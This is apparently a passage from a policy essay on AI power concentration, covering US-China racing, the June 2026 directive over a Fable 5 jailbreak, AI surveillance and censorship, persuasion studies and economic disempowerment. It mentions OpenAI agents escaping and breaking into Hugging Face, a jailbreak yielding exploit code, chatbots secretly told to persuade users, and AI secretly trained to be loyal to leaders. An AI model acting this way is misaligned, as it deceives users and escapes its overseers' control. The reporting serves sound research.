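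Most of humanity would weigh those outcomes differently. Suppose China would also have a 10% chance of losing control. If the United States held back, the chance of an uncontrolled superintelligence would be 10% of 20%, or 2%. By going ahead, U.S. leaders raise that chance to 10% to avoid an 18% chance of a superintelligence under Chinese control. An American might think this worth the risk, but a Brazilian or a Kenyan would have much less reason to.

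National security officials could accept even larger risks. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that officials might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was falling behind. *Against Aschenbrenner* similarly criticizes Aschenbrenner for putting national security first and giving too little thought to a pause.

### Who knew about the atomic bomb

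The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, but few members of Congress knew what they were paying for. The War Department hid the money in larger military budgets. In 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and his colleagues told a handful of House and Senate leaders about the bomb and asked them to get the funds approved without debate.

As a senator, Harry Truman led a committee that looked for waste in war spending. When its investigators became curious about the project's factories, Stimson persuaded him to call them off. Truman later served as vice president for 82 days without learning what the project was for. He became president when Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945, and Stimson gave him a full briefing on 25 April, less than four months before the United States bombed Hiroshima.

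The Manhattan Project was kept secret from nearly everyone who could have held it to account, but Soviet spies knew far more about it. Katzke and Futerman point out that even this project leaked key information to the Soviet Union, which became America's main rival. Secrecy may still have been the right choice in wartime, since Germany seems never to have learned how far the work had progressed.

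In 1946, a year after the atomic bomb was first used, Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission and created a joint committee to oversee it. A modern project would probably face more oversight from the start, because Congress now has permanent intelligence committees. But their members hear secrets that they cannot share with voters, and few of them could judge for themselves whether a model was safe. Oversight that began a year after AGI was first used might also be too late if the system had already given its controllers a lasting advantage.

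### The directive of 12 June 2026

The US government does not run a frontier AI project, but in June 2026 it briefly controlled access to Anthropic's best models. On 9 June the company had released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems.

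On 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter cited national security without giving details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (2026) notes that, by several accounts, this was the first export control on particular AI models rather than on chips.

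Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. The company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

Anthropic obeyed but objected. It understood the government's concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The evidence it had heard involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could also find. The company argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law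 and based on technical facts.

The administration blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities, which a senior official said had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which makes the government's motives harder to judge.

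Accounts of what prompted the order also differ. Stanciuc connects it to a jailbreak posted on X on 10 June. Anthropic later attributed it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the weakness. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, says the Commerce Department never explained the controls.

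Anthropic tested eight other models and found that all of them could produce the exploit from the Amazon report, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If those tests were fair, cutting off Fable 5 could not have kept that ability from China. Officials may have feared that the same trick would unlock something worse, but Anthropic found no sign that it did.

The government eased the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than a hundred companies and some government agencies, according to Zafar. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned the next day, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) calls the return "eagerly awaited by AI developers".

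By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also refused more harmless requests. The company had also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* links the decision to security commitments. Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. No law required Anthropic to get that approval before releasing the model.

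Officials were cautious, acting before anyone had reported harm from the bypass, and the company closed the gap in less than three weeks, perhaps sooner than it would have otherwise. But Anthropic reports that government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were that good, withdrawing a product that the company describes as reaching hundreds of millions of people was out of proportion to the danger.

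The order barred foreigners from access, which is a poor way to deal with a jailbreak, since an American criminal could use it as well as a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the order would have cut off a hospital in Germany but not the American criminal. Officials may have chosen the rule because export law, which is about foreigners, let them act quickly. People outside the United States learned that they could lose access overnight, with no vote and no appeal. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, calls the order an escalation and advises companies to consider whether they need ways to establish their users' nationality.

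The order in which access returned also fits a security mission. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, to organisations the government had approved, and the public got the safer version five days later. This order makes sense if the aim is to help defenders repair software before attackers strike, but much less sense if the main concern is how widely the benefits spread.

### One Western project or several

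The June order is also relevant to whether Western countries need a single AGI project, because it removed two models from the market within hours while the company that made them stayed private. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, examines the wider question. It defines centralisation as merging all Western AGI projects or closing all but one, so that only one organisation trains the most capable models.

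They expect centralisation to reduce racing between domestic developers, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could slow separate companies without merging them. A merger would also end any useful competition over safety, including rivals' incentive to find faults in each other's systems.

A single government project could ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling all Western chips might widen the American lead and leave more time for safety work. But a large project might be slow and bureaucratic, and China might respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal the weights or even blockading Taiwan. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, with two teams and full enmity, doubling a lead of 0.2 would cut the risk of disaster from 80% to 60%, while halving it would raise the risk to 90%. Davidson and Hadshar add that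 a government that had created the project to beat China would find it hard to explain why it was pausing.

A single project would have fewer systems to secure against theft and more money to do it. But it would also be a more tempting target, and a very large project could have as many people and buildings to protect as several small ones. Davidson and Hadshar think centralisation would probably do more to stop weaker thieves, such as criminals or small states, than China.

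A single project would concentrate power, which is the only effect whose direction they consider fairly clear. It would face no Western competitor with the expertise to expose wrongdoing. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems to the rest of the world than competing companies, which have to sell to survive. The project would be closer to the president, and they worry that its leaders could secretly train the system to be loyal to them, which would make a coup easier. Congress could require the project to share its models with private companies, but its leaders might ignore such a rule once they had enough power.

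They find the overall effect of centralisation very unclear, but their best guess is that it would be harmful because it would concentrate power. They think how well a project is designed matters more than how many projects there are. They also name beliefs that could change their minds. For instance, they put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and someone who puts it much higher could reasonably accept more concentration of power to reduce that risk.

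One reader of the essay replied that each AGI project is like drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are disastrous. If attack is easier than defence, a single bad draw could be enough for disaster, so the reader argued that the world should run as few projects as possible. If each project independently carries a 10% chance of disaster, five projects carry a combined risk of 41%.

Davidson answered that one careful laboratory might make the others safer, either by finding a way to align AI and sharing it, or by producing evidence of danger so convincing that everyone else slowed down. The reader doubted that companies would give away such valuable knowledge. Davidson conceded that the reader's view could become the stronger one once AI could design weapons able to end the world.

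The 41% figure is too high if the projects' risks are linked. If alignment is easy, all five will probably succeed, and if it is very hard, the single project will probably fail too. The urn argument is strongest where projects differ in how careful they are, because then the most reckless one determines the outcome. But a regulator could stop that project without closing the other four. Rules strict enough to do this would still leave several organisations able to build and examine frontier models, which is much of what Davidson and Hadshar want to keep, even if the reader considers such rules a form of centralisation.

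Aschenbrenner considers a national AGI project inevitable. Davidson and Hadshar agree that the government will get heavily involved, but point out that it can do so through contracts and partnerships with several companies. Events so far fit their view better, though the date by which Aschenbrenner expects the project has not passed.

### Why a race between states may defeat itself

Merging Western projects would not end the race with China. Supporters of that race assume that the first state to build a superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, one that could overcome even a rival's nuclear weapons, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and say they are also a reason to avoid racing.

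A rival state that understood the stakes would treat a government's AGI project as a threat to its survival. Stealing the research would erase the leading country's advantage. If the rival couldn't do that, it might attack the data centres before the system was ready. It might hold off if it thought it could still win, but the race would then be so close that neither side had time for safety.

AI would also be harder to control, because to give a decisive advantage it would have to improve too fast for other states to catch up, which would leave researchers less time to develop safeguards. Even a state that kept control might lose its democracy, since the few people who commanded a system able to defeat foreign armies could also use it to overpower courts and legislatures at home.

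Katzke and Futerman argue that if leaders understand these dangers, each state should prefer that neither race, and should race only if it expects the other to. They call this a trust dilemma. The table shows one state's payoffs, using their illustrative numbers.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

Let *q* be the chance that the rival holds back. A state's expected payoff is 10*q* if it holds back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, if it races. Holding back is better when 10*q* > 1 + *q*, or *q* > 1/9, so each state would need to be only about 11% confident that the other will hold back.

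This encouraging result depends on the value of racing alone, which is 2 in the table. If leaders put it at 9, they would need to be 50% confident that the rival would hold back. Above 10, no amount of trust would be enough, because each side would do better by racing. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race although both would prefer that neither did. A leader who believes that "whoever wins AI, wins" probably puts a high value on racing alone.

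*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. This is plausible if leaders take the risk of losing control seriously, but many don't yet.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a race would lead to an attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and the paper's authors find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they say leaders might take that risk again if they could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war.

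Katzke and Futerman's reasoning would apply less well if AGI brought a large but not decisive military advantage, because a government might then compete hard without provoking an attack. They reply that other states could catch up if progress were gradual, which would also weaken the reason for racing. Still, a defence ministry might think a few years of superiority well worth having.

China may not be racing to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues find little sign of such an effort in its public statements or actions, and they suspect that American technology companies have encouraged the belief that China is racing. They note that the US government has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports to China, which would be odd if the US were in an all-out race. Their evidence can't rule out a secret Chinese project. But if they are right, an American crash programme could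 prompt China to start racing.

### What the talks of autumn 2026 achieved

The United States and China took some first steps towards restraint in the autumn of 2026. After a summit in September, Washington announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*.

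US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements that followed the talks.

The incident channel could be useful even if the United States and China trust each other little. If an American AI agent escaped and broke into a Chinese company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a quick explanation might keep Beijing from mistaking the accident for an attack. But neither government promised to slow AGI development, and keeping a human involved in military decisions does not limit how fast a laboratory may build AGI.

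Katzke and Futerman point out that a public promise is a weak commitment, because a leader who breaks it loses little more than credibility. They would rather have states verify each other's behaviour, which they think is feasible because the chips and power that a superintelligence project needs would be hard to hide. Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful about the long run, because better algorithms may let developers build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, which inspectors who count chips would miss. They suggest that the two countries start with joint safety research, which could succeed even if talks on limits fail, and would make it more likely that whoever builds the first superintelligence knows how to control it.

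## How a government could use AI to control its population

A government that builds or buys AI to watch foreign enemies can use much of the same technology on its own people. Some of that use would be welcome, since almost everyone wants the state to keep public order by catching murderers, finding lost children and stopping fraud. Social control, by contrast, is the use of state power to keep rulers in office or to suppress lawful dissent. AI could make it cheaper by helping officials watch people, restrict their access to information, and change their minds.

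### Why the same tools serve both purposes

The same face-recognition cameras can find a kidnapper in a railway station or identify everyone at a peaceful march, depending on which faces the government searches for. Engineers can't prevent this by building a system that works only against criminals, because rulers decide what counts as a crime. If a country outlaws insulting the president, software that helps the police find criminals will also help them find people who mock the president.

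*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2018 contract in which a Chinese city's police ordered a facial-recognition system that could cover at least 30 million people. Such a system could help police both solve burglaries and track protesters, and the contract would look the same whichever use they cared about more.

The rules for using a surveillance tool are better evidence of whether a government is using it to control people than the tool itself. The rules that matter include who chooses the targets, whether an independent judge can refuse a search, and whether people ever learn that the police searched for them. Even good rules leave hard cases, such as when officials sincerely expect a march to turn violent but their cameras may scare away thousands of people who would have marched peacefully.

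### Surveillance without human analysts

Surveillance requires data, someone to interpret it and someone to act on the result. Governments can often collect far more data than their staff can examine. Suppose a security service intercepts 50 million messages a day. At ten seconds each, reading them all would take about 17,000 people working eight-hour shifts. If the messages average 20 words and an AI model costs $1 per million words, the model could read them all for $1,000 a day.

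A security service that needs a team of analysts for each target has to leave most people alone. AI removes that protection, which was never set in law. Beyond searching for keywords, a language model can recognise a coded joke or summarise a person's opinions and friendships from years of messages. AGI could do this about as well as a skilled analyst, for everyone at once.

Errors seriously limit AI surveillance when its targets are rare. If police scan 10 million people in search of 1,000 protest organisers, a system that recognises 99% of the organisers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else will flag 990 organisers and about 10,000 other people. Police who have to prove their case in court would find such a list hard to use, but rulers who mainly want to frighten people might not mind the mistakes.

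### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Beraja and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on whether AI surveillance suppresses dissent. They combined three kinds of records from China. A database of news reports gave them 9,267 local events between 2014 and 2020 in which people protested, made demands or issued threats such as boycotts. Government purchasing records from 2013 to 2019 included 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies. Software registrations showed what 7,837 such companies produced.

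When unrest in a prefecture (a unit of local government) rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure usually varies), police purchases of facial recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had hardly risen before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

Fast-growing cities might both have more protests and buy more technology, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather to separate the effect of unrest from that of growth. On days when there was unrest elsewhere in China, thunder or rain affected whether people also gathered locally, but it had little to do with a police department's buying plans. The unrest they could attribute to the weather also led to more purchases, and the estimated effect was even larger.

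Finding out whether the purchases worked was harder, because the police bought the most AI where they had the most unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how different places responded to weather that favoured unrest. In prefectures with one standard deviation more police AI, the effect of such weather on unrest was about a quarter smaller. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on purchases. Two of the four versions of the analysis were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the other two only at the 10% level.

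Other results support the finding. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies had no clear effect on unrest, so the pattern probably does not just reflect well-run local governments. High-resolution cameras did not reduce unrest by themselves, but cameras and AI together roughly halved the effect of weather on unrest, as one would expect if there had been too few people to interpret the video. Police departments also hired fewer officers in the year after buying AI, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

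The companies benefited too. Beraja and colleagues studied firms that won their first police contract in a place with recent unrest. Two years later, these firms had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. Some of the extra products were for shops and other commercial customers, and the firms became three times as likely to start exporting. This is probably because a police contract brings in money and gives a company access to government data, which can help it develop other products.

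A company with no interest in social control may therefore still supply the tools for it if a government will buy them, and the sale may improve the company's other products. Private ownership offers little protection in that situation, because the company profits by giving rulers what they want. Exports could also bring the technology to governments that couldn't have developed it themselves.

Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their data end in 2020, before governments could use today's language models, and cover events reported in the news. They argue that China has generally not censored reports of local unrest, and found similar results for protests, demands and threats. But the data can't show whether people did not protest because they were satisfied, afraid or already in custody. A government that silences local protests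 may also lose a useful warning that local officials are doing a bad job.

### China's rules on what a model may say

A government can also control what people learn from AI by regulating the companies that provide it. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to any company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. Companies must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep their models from producing content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. The article that sets these requirements also bans discrimination and the promotion of terrorism, so it serves public order as well as social control.

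Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people need a security assessment, and their providers must file details of their algorithms with the authorities. A company that discovers illegal content has to stop it, retrain the model and report the matter. It must also report users who break the law with its product, so the government could use chatbots to monitor the people who use them. Officials can suspend a service or pursue criminal charges, and they can block foreign services that don't comply. Companies and universities that develop AI without offering it to the public are exempt.

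TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, turns these duties into a procedure:

- Before using a source of training data, a company checks a sample and rejects the source if more than 5% of it is "illegal and unhealthy".
- The company keeps a list of at least 10,000 keywords and updates it every week.
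- It tests the model on at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer.
- It also tests at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system and history.
- It takes action, such as suspending service, against a user who enters forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day.

The Chinese government wants models to give approved answers on many subjects, so the document includes questions that a model should answer. Without them, a nervous company could make its model refuse anything to do with politics. Under the same document, companies should also watch for AI that deceives people, copies itself or helps make biological weapons. Abolishing China's AI rules because of the censorship would abolish those precautions too.

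The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard based on this document, took effect on 1 November 2025. In a note introducing its English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so often. But the basic system is working. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, 611 services had registered by November 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records 48 more in the first two months of 2026.

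Enforcement also mixes public protection with political control. *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, describes a campaign in which officials removed more than 5.6 million pieces of content. The targets included fake videos of real people and sexual material that could harm children, which many democracies also restrict. They also included "false information", a category that can cover fraud or an accurate report that embarrasses a minister. During the campaign, the makers of leading Chinese chatbots tightened their review of training data and answers.

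### What Chinese models leave out

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times. The questions covered subjects the Chinese government is known to censor, such as protests, dissidents and Taiwan, along with some less sensitive ones. The table shows how often the models refused to answer when asked in Chinese.

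| Model | Where its developer is based | Refused to answer |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 60% |
| DeepSeek | China | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 32% |
| ChatGLM | China | 10% |
| Five other models | United States | 0–2.8% |

A false answer is worse than a refusal, because the user may believe it, whereas with a refusal the user can at least see that something is missing. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. Two of the Chinese models did about as well as the American ones on this measure, so false answers were less typical of Chinese models than refusals were.

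Pan and Xu considered whether the Chinese models refused more often because they were less capable or had learned from different data. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the developers had restricted particular subjects. The Chinese models refused less often in English, but language mattered less than where the developer was based. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, came out before the 2023 rules took effect, although its academic origins might also explain its lower refusal rate. Pan and Xu stress that their comparison can't prove that regulation caused the refusals. An earlier study, *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), found that some apparent refusals are only statements that the model doesn't recognise a politician's name.

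Counting refusals can also miss censorship. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese models deflected the request, for example by directing the user to official channels, in 23% of their political answers in Chinese but only 2% in English. An inspector who counted only outright refusals would overestimate how open the models were in Chinese.

A government may also be able to influence models it doesn't regulate. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in *Nature*, links the content of state media to what models learn in training. Commercial models gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports this difference for two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus. No official had to give OpenAI or Anthropic an order, because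 if most of the Chinese text on a subject repeats the government's view, a model trained on that text will pick up some of that view unless the company's staff correct for it.

### The American order on "woke AI"

The US government has also set political requirements for the AI models it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), a law firm's note for clients, notes that the order names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an example of an ideological bias.

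That December, White House budget director Vought (2025) told agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* how to apply the order to the models they buy. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and Vought also told them to change existing contracts, according to Government Executive (2025). National security systems are exempt, though the memo encourages them to follow the rules. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) found the memo much less political than the order, and closer to how the government would treat any high-risk contract. According to PolicyRisk, a company can meet the neutrality rule by disclosing documents such as its model's standing instructions or test results. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

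Officials in both China and the United States judge whether a model's answers are politically acceptable, but the two countries' rules differ greatly in legal reach.

| | China's 2023 rules | US order of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Companies offering generative AI to the public | Companies selling language models to federal agencies |
| Before a public release | Security assessment and filing for services that could influence opinion | No requirement |
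| Worst penalty | Suspension of the service, or criminal charges | Loss of the contract |
| How a company can avoid it | Stop serving the public in mainland China | Stop selling to federal agencies |

An American company can supply the government with a model that meets officials' definition of neutral and sell a different one to everyone else, while a Chinese company can't offer the Chinese public an uncensored version. Like any buyer, a government may also set standards for what it buys, and a tax office has good reason to avoid a chatbot that lectures taxpayers about politics.

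The American order could still affect the public indirectly. Maintaining two versions of a model costs money, so a company with large federal contracts might train one model to suit the government and sell it to everyone. The words "truth-seeking" and "neutrality" leave officials a lot of discretion, and a future administration could interpret them differently. The risk would grow if the government became the largest customer for AI, since losing its business could then hurt a company as much as a fine.

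### Persuasion in the open

Besides censoring information, a government could use AI to change what people believe. AI is now better at written persuasion than people who do it for a living. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people in Britain discussed a political issue or a charity by text with either an AI or a human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had paid time to prepare.

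The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. The AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. When people were asked to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence per person and the AI raised them by 21 pence.

Much of the AI's advantage came from the amount of information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could hardly tell them apart. A government that wanted to mislead its citizens would therefore lose little persuasive power by having its AI make things up.

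However, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A state could repeat the message, but it would have to get people to sit through it. The experiments paid their participants, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

### Persuasion in secret

A chatbot that millions of people already use could slip political arguments into ordinary conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They built a chatbot for everyday tasks and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.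 Other participants kept the normal chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion changed support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The 1-point change is small enough to be due to chance. A more sensitive measure, which combined three questions, detected an effect from covert persuasion, but it was about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

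The chatbot had so few opportunities to bring up basic income that it did so in only 3.4% of conversations. In the covert group, 40% of participants never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to talk about the economy. Longer exposure might not have made the chatbot much more persuasive. People whose habits gave it more opportunities received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but they did not change their minds more.

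People in the covert group were slightly more likely than those with the normal chatbot to say that their chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. This gives a company with competitors a reason to avoid political persuasion. Velez and colleagues add that outsiders could detect covert persuasion by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers have become more political.

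A government could require people to use its chatbot for taxes, schooling and medical appointments, so that annoyed users had nowhere else to go, and it could make outside testing illegal. It could also try to persuade people for years and censor opposing arguments, which participants in Velez and colleagues' experiment could still read elsewhere. That experiment used deliberately mild instructions and a chatbot that had not been trained to be more persuasive. The result is therefore reassuring about a company that secretly changes a few instructions in a competitive market, but less so about a state that controls everything people read.

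Even a small effect could matter in a close election. If a third of voters used one chatbot and it moved 1% of them from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by about two-thirds of a percentage point. But people seldom discuss elections with AI. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.5% of American conversations with its Claude models in late September 2026, weeks before the midterms, concerned elections or voting.

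Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that if every campaign relies on the same few AI models, the companies that make them, as much as governments, could influence the result by deciding which positions the models will argue for. Equal access to the models would not solve this problem. Cheap AI persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals, but only if the suppliers allow it.

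### Limits on governments, and how purchases get around them

Several institutions can stop a government from using AI in these ways. Reporters can reveal a secret programme, courts can declare it illegal, and voters can remove the people who started it. Surveillance can weaken all of these protections because they depend on one another. An official who knows that software reads every message is less likely to contact a reporter, and without the report, nobody may sue and voters may never learn of the programme. Written rights alone are not enough. China's constitution guarantees freedom of speech and assembly, but no Chinese court can strike down a law for violating the constitution.

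American courts can strike down laws and government actions that violate the Constitution. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the police often need a judge's warrant before they search. The First Amendment prevents the government from punishing most speech, so a federal law that copied China's list of forbidden political content would almost certainly fail in court.

Both amendments restrict governments, not private companies. A company can record where its customers go, if they accept its terms and no privacy law prevents it. It can also make its chatbot refuse to discuss an election. The usual justification for exempting companies is that a company has no police force and its customers can leave. That is a good reason when several companies compete, but a poor one when a single company dominates the market or the government can obtain whatever the company collects.

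In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to demand a week or more of a person's location history from a phone company. But many phone apps also collect location data, and brokers sell it. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it did not think the ruling required a warrant for data that it bought. On that reading, an agency can buy records similar to those it would need a warrant to demand. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap, but the Senate did not pass it before that Congress ended.

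An agency with 50 analysts used to get limited value from a billion location records. With a capable AI model, it could use them to work out who attends which church, who visits a journalist and who was at a protest. Chatbot conversations would reveal even more, since people tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their politics.

The law treats buying a service differently from buying data. If the police hire a company to carry out a search for them, courts can treat the company as the government's agent, and the Fourth Amendment then applies. It is less clear whether it applies when a company gathers and analyses information for its own business and later sells the results to the police. Contractors can also make abuse harder to discover, because they may refuse to explain how their software works by claiming it is a trade secret.

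In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. Officials may still try to persuade a company, and they may choose which products the government buys. An AI company that depends on federal contracts might stop its model from discussing a subject after a friendly call from an official, and a court would struggle to tell whether the company acted out of fear or because it agreed.

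A company can refuse to let the government use its AI models for mass domestic surveillance, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon, but the government can look for another supplier. A law requiring a warrant for purchased data would restrict the agency no matter which company was willing to sell.

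## What happens when owners and rulers no longer need people's work

A company that flatters its users still needs them to pay, and a government that spies on its citizens still needs most of them to work. This dependence gives ordinary people some influence over both, even where the law gives them little. If AGI did most of the work, companies and governments would need people less, and their choices could diverge further from the public interest.

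### Why companies and states look after people

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays, argues that powerful organisations look after people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten their power by voting or rebelling, rather than out of kindness. A state that taxes wages has a reason to build schools, roads and honest courts. A software company that needs scarce engineers pays them well and may even do their laundry.

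*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about whole societies. People influence institutions explicitly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also influence institutions implicitly, because an economy or an army can't run without people. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police, and they can refuse an order. The paper argues that this implicit influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because no society has ever lacked it.

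The argument's other premise is that AGI could replace much of what people contribute. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to tasks the machines couldn't do. AGI could do most of those tasks too. Pay for work has made up about 60% of US national output for over a century. If it shrank towards zero, most households would lose their main income and governments would lose much of their tax base. AI and robots could also take over a large part of policing and fighting.

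If both premises hold, companies and states will have weaker reasons to serve people, though they might still do so. Drago and Laine think culture and institutions can resist incentives for a long time, but they expect the incentives to prevail eventually unless people change them.

### A school that no longer pays for itself

Suppose a child's schooling costs the state 100 and raises that child's lifetime wages by 400. At a tax rate of 30%, the state gets back 120. If AI cuts the wage gain to 100, the state gets back only 30. The table adds a case in between, with all sums in today's money.

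| Rise in lifetime wages | Tax the state gets back | Treasury's gain or loss | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 120 | +20 | +300 |
| 200 | 60 | −40 | +100 |
| 100 | 30 | −70 | 0 |

In the middle case, schooling is worth twice what it costs, but the treasury loses money on it. For any wage gain between 100 and 333, schooling is worth more than it costs but still loses the treasury money. Below 100, schooling is worth its cost only if benefits the table leaves out, such as helping people understand the world and govern themselves, make up the difference.

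Few governments run schools purely for profit. AI tutors might make schooling cheaper, and at a cost of 25 the treasury would gain slightly more than it spent, even with the smallest wage gain. A government that taxed a booming AI industry might afford schools more easily than it does now. But a finance minister who wanted to close them would no longer have to worry about the lost revenue.

### A company that no longer needs its staff's cooperation

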